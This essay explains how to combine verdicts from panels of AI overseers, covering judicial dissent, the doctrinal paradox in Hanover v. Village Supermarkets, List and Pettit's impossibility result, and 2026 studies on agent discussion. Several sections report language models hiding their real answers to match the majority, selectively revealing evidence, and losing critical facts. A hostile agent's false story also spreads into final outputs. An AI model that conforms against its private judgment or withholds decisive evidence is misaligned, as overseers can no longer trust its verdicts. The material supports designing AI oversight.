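Better evidence comes from how dissent rates change when dissenting becomes harder or easier. Across twelve circuits from 1990 to 2006, a 10 percent heavier caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7 percent lower (for example, 2.8 percent of cases instead of 3.0). Courts with more judges, where any two colleagues sit together less often and have less reason to keep each other happy, had more dissents. The finding about court size is less certain. When Congress split the old Fifth Circuit in two, its dissent rate fell from 3.6 to 1.7 percent,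 as the theory predicts for a smaller court, but on a closer look Epstein and colleagues attributed the fall to a growing caseload. Heavier caseloads may also reduce dissent partly because busy judges notice less.

Dissent aversion would also explain some of the mixed-panel effects in federal courts. A Republican appointee who votes with two Democratic appointees on a panel may have learned something from them, or may still disagree but not have thought the case worth dissenting over.

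The most direct evidence comes from the Supreme Court, where researchers have compared justices' votes in conference with their final votes. In the 1969 to 1985 terms, at least one justice switched in 36.6 percent of cases, generally towards the majority. Justice White moved to the majority in 22.5 percent of the cases where he had started in the minority, and made the opposite move in 3.3 percent. This pattern could reflect either persuasion or surrender, since a majority usually has more people to make good arguments. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the switchers privately thought afterwards, which researchers can at least ask a language model.

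### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, did so, and built a simple mathematical model of what they expected to find. Each member of a group holds a private belief, which is right or wrong, and makes a public statement that the others can see. In each round a member looks at what the others last said. If most of them share its belief, it states that belief. If most of them disagree, it has two options:

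- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer instead of its own. It then comes to believe that answer with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Otherwise it states its own belief.

Members who state their beliefs may also reconsider when they see dissent. The net correction rate, γ (gamma), measures how much more often reconsidering moves a member from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If a member surrounded by dissent reconsiders half the time, and ends up right in 80 percent of those cases, γ is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.3.

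Now take the hardest case, a group in which nearly everyone is wrong. For each member who is right, speaking up wins converts at a net rate of (1 − c)γ per round. Withholding loses believers at a rate of c × a, because some of those who go along with the majority come to believe it. The correct minority grows only if the first number is larger. The two are equal at a critical withholding rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

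With γ = 0.3 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. If members withhold 20 percent of the time, the gain is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the right answer spreads. If they withhold half the time, the gain falls to 0.15, the loss rises to 0.25, and the right answer dies out.

If a is zero, c* is 1, so a group whose members hide their opinions but don't change them can still recover from a mistake, as long as a few speak up. Raising a to 0.8 lowers c* to 0.27, so a group whose members readily adopt the opinions they hear needs more open dissent to recover. The formula assumes that each member sees at least three others, so it does not apply directly to a panel of three, where each member sees only two.

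### Honest instructions and reasoning models

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues set up hiring panels of five agents, all copies of one language model. A shared briefing listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Each agent also had private notes. Together, the notes showed which candidate was stronger, but most agents couldn't tell from their own notes alone. The agents answered independently and then went through three rounds of discussion. In each round they announced a recommendation and could reveal one private note. In a separate request, the researchers asked each agent for an answer that no other agent would see.

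Each panel got one of three instructions. The first told agents to give their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, the second did not address this, and the third told them to "defer to the group's emerging consensus" unless certain it was wrong. Across nine models, withholding rose from the first instruction to the third. The benefit of discussion over a simple vote shrank as withholding rose above each panel's critical rate. The pattern also held on a set of hidden-clue puzzles and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a third additional test.

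Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, stated their dissent more often than the others, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily. This lowered c* so far that they stayed above it under all three instructions. They tended to reveal the notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right candidate. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues turned reasoning off or down in six models, and the gain increased in all of them.

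They also set the withholding rate directly in four models by using software to replace every public answer. When the software substituted the majority's answer, discussion had almost no benefit. When it substituted each agent's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models were already giving the same answers in public as in private, so telling them to be honest could change little.

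The experiment's measure of "withholding" is somewhat broader than the word suggests. It counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round, even if new evidence gave it good reason to change its mind. For the reasoning models, the shared evidence supported the majority in most of these rounds. The mathematical model also predicts too few recoveries from a wrong majority, because real panels recovered when an agent revealed a decisive note and the model doesn't include notes. The role of private notes may matter more than the formula for a panel of overseers. If every judge reads the same transcript, nobody has a private note to reveal, so discussion can help less than it did in the experiment.

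### What stays behind when a model gives in

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined models' internal states rather than relying on private answers, which are still only outputs. The questions had an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer Madrid, a model has to work out that the church is in Spain, which the question doesn't mention. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model had to answer again. At that point, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's internal state makes it more likely to produce, to check whether "Spain" was still there.

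The models gave in at rates ranging from 8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the missing country or city appeared among the top 100 candidate words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated place did. The difference was 22 to 24 points for two other models and only 3 for Llama. This suggests that some models work out the premise of the right answer while stating the wrong one.

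Ni and Zou say that this isn't belief. The model could be computing Spain afresh from the question, and the signal survived in all four models when they hid the earlier answer. Pushing the internal state back towards the premise sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but had no effect in the other two. A missing signal doesn't show that a model was persuaded, either. The signal almost disappeared in three of the four models when a coordinator simply ordered them to report a particular answer.

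Replacing votes with answers read from the models' internals would not help either. Ni and Zou compared majorities of stated answers with majorities of these internal answers in free debates among three copies of a model. After the first round of discussion, the stated answers were at least as accurate for every model (0.76 against 0.71 for Qwen3.5-4B).

Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89 percent of the time when its own earlier answer was hidden, compared with 8 percent when it was visible. Two other models also gave in more when their answers were hidden, while Llama gave in somewhat less (71 percent instead of 90). Whether a judge model can see its first verdict when it votes again may therefore matter as much as anything it receives from the other judges. These were small open models answering factual questions they had already got right, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a large model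 judging a long transcript.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A group can reach a defensible verdict and still lose the information needed to check it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change a reader's judgment. They divided the facts among several agents, gave each agent a starting position, and tracked which facts still appeared in any agent's messages after each round.

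After three rounds, panels had lost between 21.7 and 72.4 percent of the critical facts, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could talk to each other. On the news issues, panels of GPT-4.1 lost 67.8 percent in full discussion but 19.2 percent when the agents went through three rounds without hearing from one another, so the number of rounds alone doesn't explain the loss. The facts that survived were more general than those that were lost. The agents' positions also converged, most often on the answer the same model gave when asked directly.

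A fact that no longer appears in a message isn't necessarily forgotten, and any summary leaves things out. Wan and colleagues therefore tested panels on dilemmas with a clear answer, which a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The panels got 19.2 percent of these wrong. That figure probably makes discussion look worse than it is, because the panels couldn't do better than a model that had got every case right, and each panel member began with only some of the facts.

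Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but saved hardly any more of the facts. Mixing models worked better. Panels of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8 percent of the critical facts, while panels of three GPT versions kept 35.7 percent. When one hostile agent argued from a false story, that story appeared in 58.9 percent of final outputs, although GPT-4.1 could recognize every such story as false when it had the complete article.

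### Judge models that gain from debate

The studies so far gave agents different evidence or grouped them with hostile agents. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to ordinary oversight, in which several judges see the same material. The judges answered, read one another's responses and answered again until they all agreed or ran out of rounds. The table compares the accuracy of this debate with that of a majority vote on two tests. In LLMBar, judges choose which of two answers follows an instruction better. BIG-Bench is a collection of reasoning problems.

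| Model | LLMBar, vote | LLMBar, debate | BIG-Bench, vote | BIG-Bench, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.8% | 58.8% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.2% | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.3% | 62.6% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 77.8% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

Debate helped every model on LLMBar, but the margins of error were two to three points, and only the gains for Gemini and Qwen were clearly larger than that. A gain of four points is still more than Kohli got from any reweighting of votes on the natural-language tests. On BIG-Bench, debate lowered Llama's score by almost eight points. Debate can evidently spread bad arguments as well as good ones, depending on the task.

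Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats the initial majority vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one judge starts out reasoning correctly and that judges who understand a task in the same way respond independently. Panels of similar models often violate both assumptions. On some items every one of Kohli's judges was wrong, and in such cases no judge has a correct answer to share in discussion.

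### Two votes with a discussion in between

A private vote before any discussion makes sense, because nobody can reconstruct the independent votes afterwards. Each overseer should review the case alone and record a verdict, the reasons for it and the facts it relies on. Judge models should get separate requests, and people should get a form that locks once they submit it. If everyone agrees, the panel can stop there, as in Hu and colleagues' procedure, although a person should still check a sample of unanimous verdicts.

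If the votes differ, the overseers exchange reasons. They should all be able to see the full list of facts from the first round throughout the exchange, so that a fact isn't lost when the latest message omits it. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of this kind but haven't tested one. Leaving out the vote count may slightly reduce the majority's influence, though the reasons usually reveal the votes.

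The second vote should be private too. The prompt should show a judge model its own first verdict and instruct it to answer honestly even if no other overseer agrees. If the model changes its verdict, it should name the fact or argument that changed it. The private vote needs a separate request from any public answer, because Mansuri and colleagues found that a model asked for both in the same reply tends to make them match.

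The developer keeps the votes from before and after discussion, and decides in advance which will count by using test items with known answers. Suppose discussion reverses the panel's verdict on 30 of 300 test items. If 20 of those go from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, discussion has added 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the second vote should count. The first vote should count if those numbers are reversed.

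When many overseers change their votes between rounds, the cause could be evidence or pressure, and some of the changes may not come from the discussion. Mansuri and colleagues found that weaker models changed their private answers even in rounds with no dissent and no new evidence. Asking a few overseers to vote again without showing them anything new gives a baseline rate of switching to subtract. If most of the remaining switches come from overseers who cite a fact they lacked in the first round, persuasion is the likelier explanation. If they cite nothing, or move towards the majority whichever side is right, the panel is probably conforming.

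If a panel votes three to two before discussion and five to nothing after it, the second vote shouldn't count as five separate opinions, and the panel's effective number of votes has to be calculated from the first round. A small shift is also hard to interpret, because the overseers may have weighed the objections and found them weak, or they may be models that never revise a verdict. To find out which, a developer can run a few cases where the right answer is known and the first vote was wrong, give one member a correct argument, and see whether any votes change.

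## Voting on each issue or on the outcome

There is only one sensible way to count a panel's final votes when a case depends on a single question. When it depends on two or more, a court can count the votes on each question or on the outcome, and the two methods can give opposite results from the same votes.

In outcome voting, each member answers all the questions alone and votes for a result, and the panel counts those votes. In issue voting, the members vote on each question separately and derive the result from the majority answers. A doctrinal paradox is a set of votes for which the two methods give different results. Courts have long faced this problem, mostly without comment, but in 2015 three Third Circuit judges argued about it openly.

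### The supermarket case

In *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc.*, Judge Fuentes (2015) describes a fight over a plot of land in Hanover, New Jersey. The owner, Hanover Realty, had agreed in 2012 to develop the land for a Wegmans supermarket. If it didn't get the permits within two years, Wegmans could withdraw. Village Supermarkets, which owns a ShopRite about two miles from the site, challenged a flood permit, a wetlands permit, a road permit and the approval of the site plan. Hanover Realty sued Village for attempted monopolization, claiming that the challenges were a sham to keep a competitor out. The trial court dismissed the suit.

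Two questions divided the panel on appeal. The first was antitrust standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered the kind of injury antitrust law exists to prevent. In the Third Circuit, such a plaintiff is normally a competitor or customer in the affected market. Hanover Realty was neither, but a narrow exception covers injuries "inextricably intertwined" with the harm to competition. The second question was immunity. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine generally protects a company from antitrust claims over its petitions to agencies or courts, unless the petitioning was a sham.

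| Judge | Does Hanover Realty have standing? | Is Village immune? | Should the suit go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ambro | No | No | No |
| Greenberg | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Village lost both of its arguments by two votes to one, but two of the three judges thought that Village should win. Ambro, whose vote decided the case, still believed that Hanover Realty lacked standing, but he accepted his colleagues' view on that point as the court's, then considered immunity and voted to let the suit continue. Fuentes endorsed this method in a footnote. Greenberg dissented.

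The paradox also arose at the Supreme Court in *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), when five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C., sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three of the five thought Congress could allow such suits even though the district isn't a state, and the other two thought the district counted as a state. Six justices rejected the first argument and seven rejected the second, but the law survived because the Court counted votes on the result. David Cohen (2012) finds another paradox in *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010), which applied the right to bear arms to state and local laws. The side defending gun regulation would have won if the justices had voted issue by issue.

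Estimates of how common such cases are differ. The law professor John Rogers estimated that the choice of method would certainly have changed the result in 20 or 30 Supreme Court cases, a figure Chilton and Tingley (2012) repeat in *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law*. Ambro, working from an earlier article by Rogers, put the number at 14 to 16. Judges can hide a paradox by not giving their views on issues they don't need to decide, so any count from published opinions is probably too low.

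### Ambro's reasons for giving way

Ambro began by admitting that he knew of no law that specified which method to use. His first argument was that a court settles the dispute before it and also, through its opinions, declares the law for everyone else. If Village had won, the opinions would have shown a majority against it on every point that mattered. Ambro asked why a court that accepted such a result should write opinions at all, when it could save time and paper by issuing bare orders.

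The second argument was a thought experiment about timing. Parties in federal court generally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal, so one appeal often raises several issues. Suppose instead that they could appeal each ruling immediately. The trial court finds that Hanover Realty has standing, Village appeals, and the panel affirms over Ambro's dissent. The trial court then finds that Village is immune, Hanover Realty appeals, and the panel reverses over Greenberg's dissent. Hanover Realty wins both appeals, and neither decision would seem strange. The rule about waiting exists to save effort, so Ambro saw no reason for it to change who wins.

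He also argued that appellate judges deliberate on each issue and produce a result together, unlike gymnastics judges, who score alone and leave someone else to add up the scores. Under outcome voting, a judge who loses on the first issue is in effect excluded from the second, however much that judge has to say about it.

Ambro kept his conclusion narrow. Everyone in this case agreed on the issues and their order, and either issue was enough to decide the suit. He did not promise to vote this way again, and he accepted that in a death-penalty case the result might matter more than the method.

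### Greenberg's arithmetic

Greenberg thought the panel only needed to count how many judges would rule for each party. He imagined the appeal coming before a single judge. He and Ambro would each have ruled for Village, and only Fuentes would have ruled for Hanover Realty. Two out of three is a majority, and Greenberg couldn't see why deciding the case together should reverse the result that two of them would have reached alone.

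Long practice also supported Greenberg. An appeals court reviews a lower court's judgment, not its opinion, and may affirm for reasons the lower court never mentioned. It seemed to follow that two appellate judges could affirm for different reasons. Greenberg also did not accept that the majority's view of standing bound Ambro. The panel had not yet filed its opinion, so it wasn't yet law, and a judge who had to defer to colleagues within a case could never dissent.

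Ambro's separate-appeals argument is his hardest to answer, and Greenberg replied only that the events it describes hadn't happened. That's true, but it doesn't explain why the timing of an appeal should decide who wins it.

His reply on guidance was more inventive. He wrote that under outcome voting, trial courts could follow a three-part rule: on the same facts, a plaintiff wins if the case raises only standing, wins if it raises only immunity, and loses if it raises both. No judge on the panel believed all three parts, but trial courts could apply them easily enough. The problem is that a defendant could win by making two arguments that would each lose alone.

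Greenberg pointed out that if Ambro had stopped after finding no standing, the vote on immunity would have been one to one. A tied appeals court leaves the trial court's decision in place, so Village would have won under either method. Greenberg also noted, with some irritation, that his own opinion on standing had helped to defeat the result he wanted. If he had written only about immunity, Ambro would have had no majority to defer to. The result of issue voting can therefore depend on which members choose to answer which questions, unless every member has to answer all of them.

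### Four proposals

Law professors had been arguing about this for more than two decades before *Hanover*. David Post and Steven Salop think courts should vote by issue, at least in most cases. In *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy* (1996), they object that outcome voting gives limited guidance and makes the law incoherent and path-dependent, so that results depend on the order in which questions arrive. Ambro's two imaginary appeals illustrate this path dependence. If the Third Circuit had settled standing in an earlier case, even Ambro would have been bound by it in this one, and Hanover Realty would have won under either method. The same judges with the same opinions would reach different results depending on which case came first. People who have to plan around the law, including most of those who never go to court, have good reason to dislike that.

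Rogers (1996) defends outcome voting in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, arguing that judges should never vote against the result of their own reasoning. The Supreme Court issues opinions, and so presents itself as deciding by reason. When a justice casts the deciding vote against their own reasoning, someone gains or loses legal rights on a basis the justice doesn't believe in. Rogers searched more than 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have done this and found that only two justices had before 1989, both in one 1971 case.

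Two more followed. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), Justice Kennedy did not think the defendant's confession was coerced. Five colleagues disagreed, so he accepted their view and then cast the fifth vote for finding that using the confession had harmed the defendant. Rogers complained that neither Kennedy nor Justice White, who had cast a similar vote in 1989, offered a tenable justification. Ambro gave a long justification, so that complaint doesn't apply to him, but the other part of the objection does. Village can say that it lost even though most of the judges on the panel thought it should win.

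Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue in *The One and the Many* that neither method is always better. They want judges who face a paradox to discuss it and hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would consider whether the result or the reasoning matters more, whether the issues are independent of one another, how serious the consequences are, and what lower courts and the court itself need from the decision. They might then choose different methods for a prisoner facing execution and a company seeking clarity about antitrust standing, and they would have to state their reasons.

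Nash, in *A context-sensitive voting protocol paradigm for multimember courts*, agrees that the method should vary but worries that judges will disagree about the metavote too, particularly if it depends on a long list of factors. Nash prefers a clearer rule that treats all subjects alike. As Ambro quotes the test, a court should vote by issue if the arguments "would constitute independent appeals" supposing the parties could appeal before final judgment. Emory Law, where Nash teaches, reports in *3rd Circuit cites Nash on whether judges should vote issues or outcomes* that Ambro relied on this test and that Greenberg found support for outcome voting in the same article.

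### Who draws up the list of issues

Issue voting requires a list of issues, and whoever writes the list may decide the case. Suppose three judges hear a lawsuit over an alleged breach of contract. One thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. The second thinks the defendant broke its terms but the contract was invalid, and the third thinks the contract was valid but nobody breached it. If the presiding judge asks whether the defendant is liable, they vote no, two to one. If the presiding judge asks about validity and breach separately, they vote yes on both, and the defendant pays. Greenberg feared that a judge who was losing could split an issue into smaller ones until there was no longer a majority.

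Ambro trusted professional norms to prevent most of this. Courts also have legal doctrine, which, as Kornhauser and Sager point out in *The Many as One*, determines which issues matter in a contract case and how they combine, so judges don't have to keep asking for the reasons behind the reasons. Outside a court, it is often unclear where to stop. Kornhauser and Sager imagine a community considering whether to ease restrictions on abortion. A third of its members support the change on grounds of equality, another third on grounds of personal autonomy, and the rest oppose it. Each principle would lose a separate vote, though two-thirds of the members want the change and may be surer of that than of any principle behind it.

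Some questions shouldn't be split into separate issues. In another of their examples, two of three friends want to eat at a bistro, one for the food and one because it's nearby. Voting first on whether quality should decide and then on which food is better would send them to a rib restaurant, which only the third friend wants. Kornhauser and Sager see no reason to vote this way, because the friends are adding up their preferences and nobody owes the others an explanation. The same applies to human raters asked which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

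Outcome voting avoids the problem when votes are counted, because judges can vote for a result without a list of issues. A metavote doesn't avoid it, because judges can't tell that they have a paradox until they agree on what the issues are. Nash's test does somewhat better because it defines a separate issue, though judges still have to apply the definition. The test also carries over fairly well to software, where a developer can ask whether a check could run by itself at an earlier stage and stop the agent there.

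### Voting with an eye on the count

A judge who cares only about who wins gains nothing by voting insincerely under outcome voting, because with two possible results and a simple majority, a vote for the other side can only hurt the side the judge prefers. An insincere vote can help under issue voting, as it could have for Greenberg. He wanted the suit to end, and if he had pretended to believe that Hanover Realty lacked standing, he and Ambro would have formed a majority to end it on that ground. He answered honestly and did not get the result he wanted.

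However, judges usually want to influence the rule the court announces as well as who wins, and only the winning side writes that rule. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, by Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, models courts that decide cases and make rules at the same time. It concludes that judges may vote insincerely on the outcome too, especially in extreme cases. The resulting majorities make the court look less divided than it is. Outcome voting therefore removes one reason to vote insincerely but not the wish to influence the rule. That wish matters less for a panel of AI overseers that only approves or blocks and writes no rules.

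The metavote is the most exposed of the four proposals to self-interested voting, because the judges already know what outcome each method will produce. *Hanover* amounted to an informal metavote, and in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, Post half-seriously suggested that Fuentes and Ambro had made issue voting a precedent by two votes to one. But Fuentes and Greenberg each voted for the method under which his own side won. Both may have been sincere. Ambro's is the only vote that self-interest can't easily explain, because he chose a method that went against his own view of the case.

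A rule fixed by type of issue, like Nash's, leaves less room for this if people follow it. *Voting protocols as informal judicial institutions*, a study of the Mexican Supreme Court, argues that judges sometimes break unwritten voting rules to advance the policies they prefer, and that polarization can weaken the informal penalties for doing so. A developer has an advantage here because software can count the votes the same way whatever the overseers argue.

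### Why no method gets everything

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no method of counting votes can avoid the paradox altogether if it also has to meet some modest conditions.

Start with what they assume about the members of the group. There are at least two of them, and they judge some linked propositions, including P, Q and "P and Q". Each member's own answers are complete (the member accepts either a proposition or its negation), consistent (never both), and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the accepted answers). The group's answers should have the same three properties. The counting method should also meet three conditions:

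- Universal domain: it works for every combination of votes that such members could cast.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No method satisfies all of these conditions. To prove this for a group of three, suppose the first member accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. Then P, Q, and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so by anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, then rejecting "not both P and Q" commits it to "P and Q", and therefore to P, which it has rejected.

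The proof doesn't depend on majority rule, so the same problem arises under a two-thirds rule or a rule that one vote is enough. Every panel has to give something up, and what it gives up depends on the method it uses.

| How the panel decides | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Issue voting | Systematicity, because the votes on the result don't determine the result |
| Outcome voting, with no answer announced on the issues | Completeness |
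| Outcome voting, with majority answers announced on the issues too | Deductive closure, because the result doesn't follow from the announced answers |
| One member's answers stand for the whole panel | Anonymity |
| Members talk until their views line up | Universal domain, because the method works only if they succeed |
| Unanimity on every proposition | Completeness, because the panel has no answer where members disagree |

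List and Pettit place issue voting under systematicity. Outcome voting is harder to place because its classification depends on what the court publishes. Greenberg's three-part rule for trial courts belongs in the third row because, under it, the court accepts standing, rejects immunity, and still dismisses the suit. A metavote or Nash's test selects one of the first three rows for each case, along with that row's drawback.

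Many panels never have to choose between voting on each issue and voting on the outcome, and they can tell in advance from the rules that link their answers. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) proves that majority voting on every question never breaks a rule that all members follow exactly when each rule can be written so that it links no more than two answers. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, so if the majority answers broke a rule about two questions, that member would have broken it too. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the majority answers can break a rule about three questions even when every member follows it. For example, "If the message contains a password, block it" links only two answers, so majority voting can't break it if every member follows it. Majority voting can break "If the message is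 authorized and contains nothing confidential, send it" because that rule links three.

### Whether an agent may send a message

Suppose a manager asks a company's AI agent to sort out delivery dates with a supplier. The agent drafts an email that proposes new dates and attaches a production forecast. Company policy lets the agent send any message that someone has authorized and that contains no confidential data, but no others. Three overseers review the draft. The first sees no problem. The second thinks the forecast is confidential. The third thinks the forecast is fine to share but that the manager wanted the agent to ask about dates, not to propose them.

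| Overseer | Authorized? | Free of confidential data? | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The email is sent under issue voting but blocked under outcome voting. When a policy requires every condition to hold, the two methods can disagree only in this direction. If most overseers would send a message, most must have answered yes to each question, so the message is sent under issue voting too. Issue voting also allows the paradoxical cases, in which most overseers answer yes to each question but most would block the message. When any one of several grounds is enough, as in *Tidewater*, the methods can disagree only in the opposite direction.

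The gap widens as a policy gets longer. If a third requirement is that the message goes to the right person, and each overseer objects to a different one of the three, every requirement still passes by two votes to one. Under issue voting, the message is sent even though all three overseers would block it. List and Pettit describe the same pattern among three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. All three refuse, each for a different reason, yet a majority supports every premise in favor.

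Courts meet the paradox rarely enough to improvise, but an agent that sends thousands of messages will meet it all the time. Let p be the chance that an overseer answers yes to a question, and suppose that all the answers are independent. For the two-question pattern, one overseer has to answer yes twice, another yes and then no, and the third no and then yes. There are six ways to assign those roles:

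chance of a paradox = 6 × p² × p(1 − p) × (1 − p)p = 6p⁴(1 − p)²

If p is 0.9, this comes to about 3.9 percent, or 39 in every thousand messages. The real figure is probably lower, because judge models tend to agree more often than independent voters would. But even a tenth of the 3.9 percent would mean several disputed messages a day for a busy agent.

### Fixing the method before the votes come in

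Once someone has seen the table of votes, choosing a method is the same as choosing whether to send the email. That person may well have a stake in the answer, such as a deadline or a waiting customer. Someone who chooses the method separately for each message and wants the work done will tend to choose issue voting whenever the methods disagree, and the company would then have a permissive rule that nobody had decided to adopt. If the person chooses outcome voting for some messages and issue voting for others, an outsider can't tell good judgment from convenience, just as nobody can tell with Fuentes and Greenberg.

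Settling the method first is easier for a new panel than for an old court. Chilton and Tingley give similar advice about international courts, which have multiplied in recent decades. They found that the founders of these courts had not specified what should happen when the same votes justify two results, and they urge designers to consider the choice when they write a court's procedures. A ruling that its own reasoning contradicts is especially risky for an international court because losing states can ignore the court.

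For an AI panel, the method has to specify the exact questions, how the answers combine, and how the votes count. If the questions aren't fixed, someone can change the result by splitting "authorized" into "asked for by a manager" and "within what the manager asked for". Every overseer should answer every question, even after a no that settles its vote, or the panel will have Greenberg's problem of results that depend on who didn't answer. Whoever runs the panel can change the method later, but only for messages the overseers haven't yet reviewed.

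It also helps to ask each overseer directly whether to send the message, rather than only inferring this from its other two answers. List and Pettit assume that each member's answers are consistent, but a judge model's may not be. An overseer that answers yes to both questions and still votes to block could simply be inconsistent. But Kornhauser and Sager point out that people can have good grounds for a conclusion that the listed reasons don't capture. For example, the overseer may have detected that the supplier's address is one letter off. Someone should review such a vote before the email goes out and, if the overseer was right, add a question to the list for next time.

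The strongest argument against a fixed method is Kornhauser and Sager's, that no single rule suits every case. But a developer can, like Nash, fix a different method for each kind of decision, as long as the kind is clear before anyone votes. Outcome voting seems safer for emails, payments and deletions, which are hard to undo, because it stops the agent when most overseers see some reason to stop. Issue voting makes more sense when later decisions will build on the separate answers, such as when a panel is settling what counts as authorization for a whole class of requests. Which method is right more often depends on how accurate the overseers are on each question.

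## Which voting method is more often right, and how it applies to rubric grading

How much it matters whether issue voting or outcome voting is more accurate depends on how often they disagree. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how often they disagree when a result requires two conditions, as with the agent's email. The paradox occurs exactly when more than half of the members accept the first condition, more than half accept the second, and fewer than half accept both.

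A consistent judge can accept both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Suppose all four opinions are equally likely and the judges form them independently. Each judge then accepts each condition half the time, so p = 1/2. With that value, the earlier formula for three overseers, 6p⁴(1 − p)², gives 6/64, which means the methods disagree in 9.4 percent of cases.

The figure rises to 21.6 percent with 11 judges and 24.9 percent with 31, approaching 25 percent as the panel grows. On a very large panel, about a quarter of the judges accept both conditions, so outcome voting nearly always gives a no. The majority on each condition is equally likely to be yes or no, so issue voting gives a yes a quarter of the time.

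The limit of 25 percent holds only if the opinions are exactly equally likely. If the chance of accepting both conditions is 26 percent and the chance of rejecting both is 24 percent, the paradox becomes almost certain as the panel grows (34 percent with 101 judges, 61 percent with 1,501). A slightly different shift sends the probability of a paradox towards zero. But these shifts don't have much effect until there are hundreds of judges. With three judges, the probability stays just under 10 percent under either shift. The highest of List's figures for three judges is 21.6 percent, on a panel where hardly anyone rejects both conditions.

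### Three judges, each right 80 percent of the time

Suppose each condition either holds or doesn't, and three judges are each right about each condition 80 percent of the time. The judges err independently of one another, and a mistake on one condition doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely.

Under issue voting, the majority is right about each condition 89.6 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of three such judges. If both conditions hold, the panel has to be right about both, which happens 80.3 percent of the time (0.896 × 0.896). Under outcome voting, a judge in that case votes yes only if they get both conditions right, which happens 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The majority of three such votes is right 70.5 percent of the time.

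If one condition holds and the other fails, issue voting goes wrong only when the majority is right about the first and wrong about the second. The chance of that is 0.896 × 0.104, or 9.3 percent, so issue voting is right 90.7 percent of the time. When judges vote on the outcome instead, a single judge votes incorrectly only by making the same combination of calls, which happens 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Each judge is therefore right 84 percent of the time, and the majority of three is right 93.1 percent of the time.

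| What is true | Issue voting is right | Outcome voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One fails | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Both fail | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Outcome voting is stricter here, as it was for the email. It stops a few more bad cases but rejects many more good ones. The 9.8-point gap in the top row equals the chance of a paradox when both conditions hold.

Overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the conditions hold. If each holds half the time, independently, issue voting is right in 90.1 percent of cases and outcome voting in 89.1 percent. Outcome voting is more accurate only when each condition holds less than about 38 percent of the time, so that fewer than one case in seven deserves a yes. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, likewise found more generally that issue voting is usually more accurate, but that outcome voting does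 better on small panels, with less competent voters, and where the conditions rarely hold.

Adding judges doesn't always make outcome voting more accurate. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time on each condition, a single judge recognizes that both hold only 49 percent of the time, so a very large panel would nearly always reject a good case. List shows that judges must be right more than √0.5, or about 71 percent, of the time on each condition to avoid this problem. With issue voting, they only need to be right more than half the time.

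### What a wrong yes costs

Most people would rather block a harmless email than leak a confidential one, so a wrong yes may deserve more weight than a wrong no. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the methods with different weights on two error rates, the chance of a no when both conditions hold and the chance of a yes when exactly one fails. They prove that with equal weights, issue voting is better for every odd panel size from three up and every level of competence above 50 percent. With three judges, outcome voting is better only if a wrong yes carries a share of the total weight greater than the judges' competence. For judges who are right 80 percent of the time, a wrong yes must therefore count more than four times as much as a wrong no. The required ratio rises with panel size. At 75 percent competence, it is 3 to 1 for three judges and about 11 to 1 for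 eleven.

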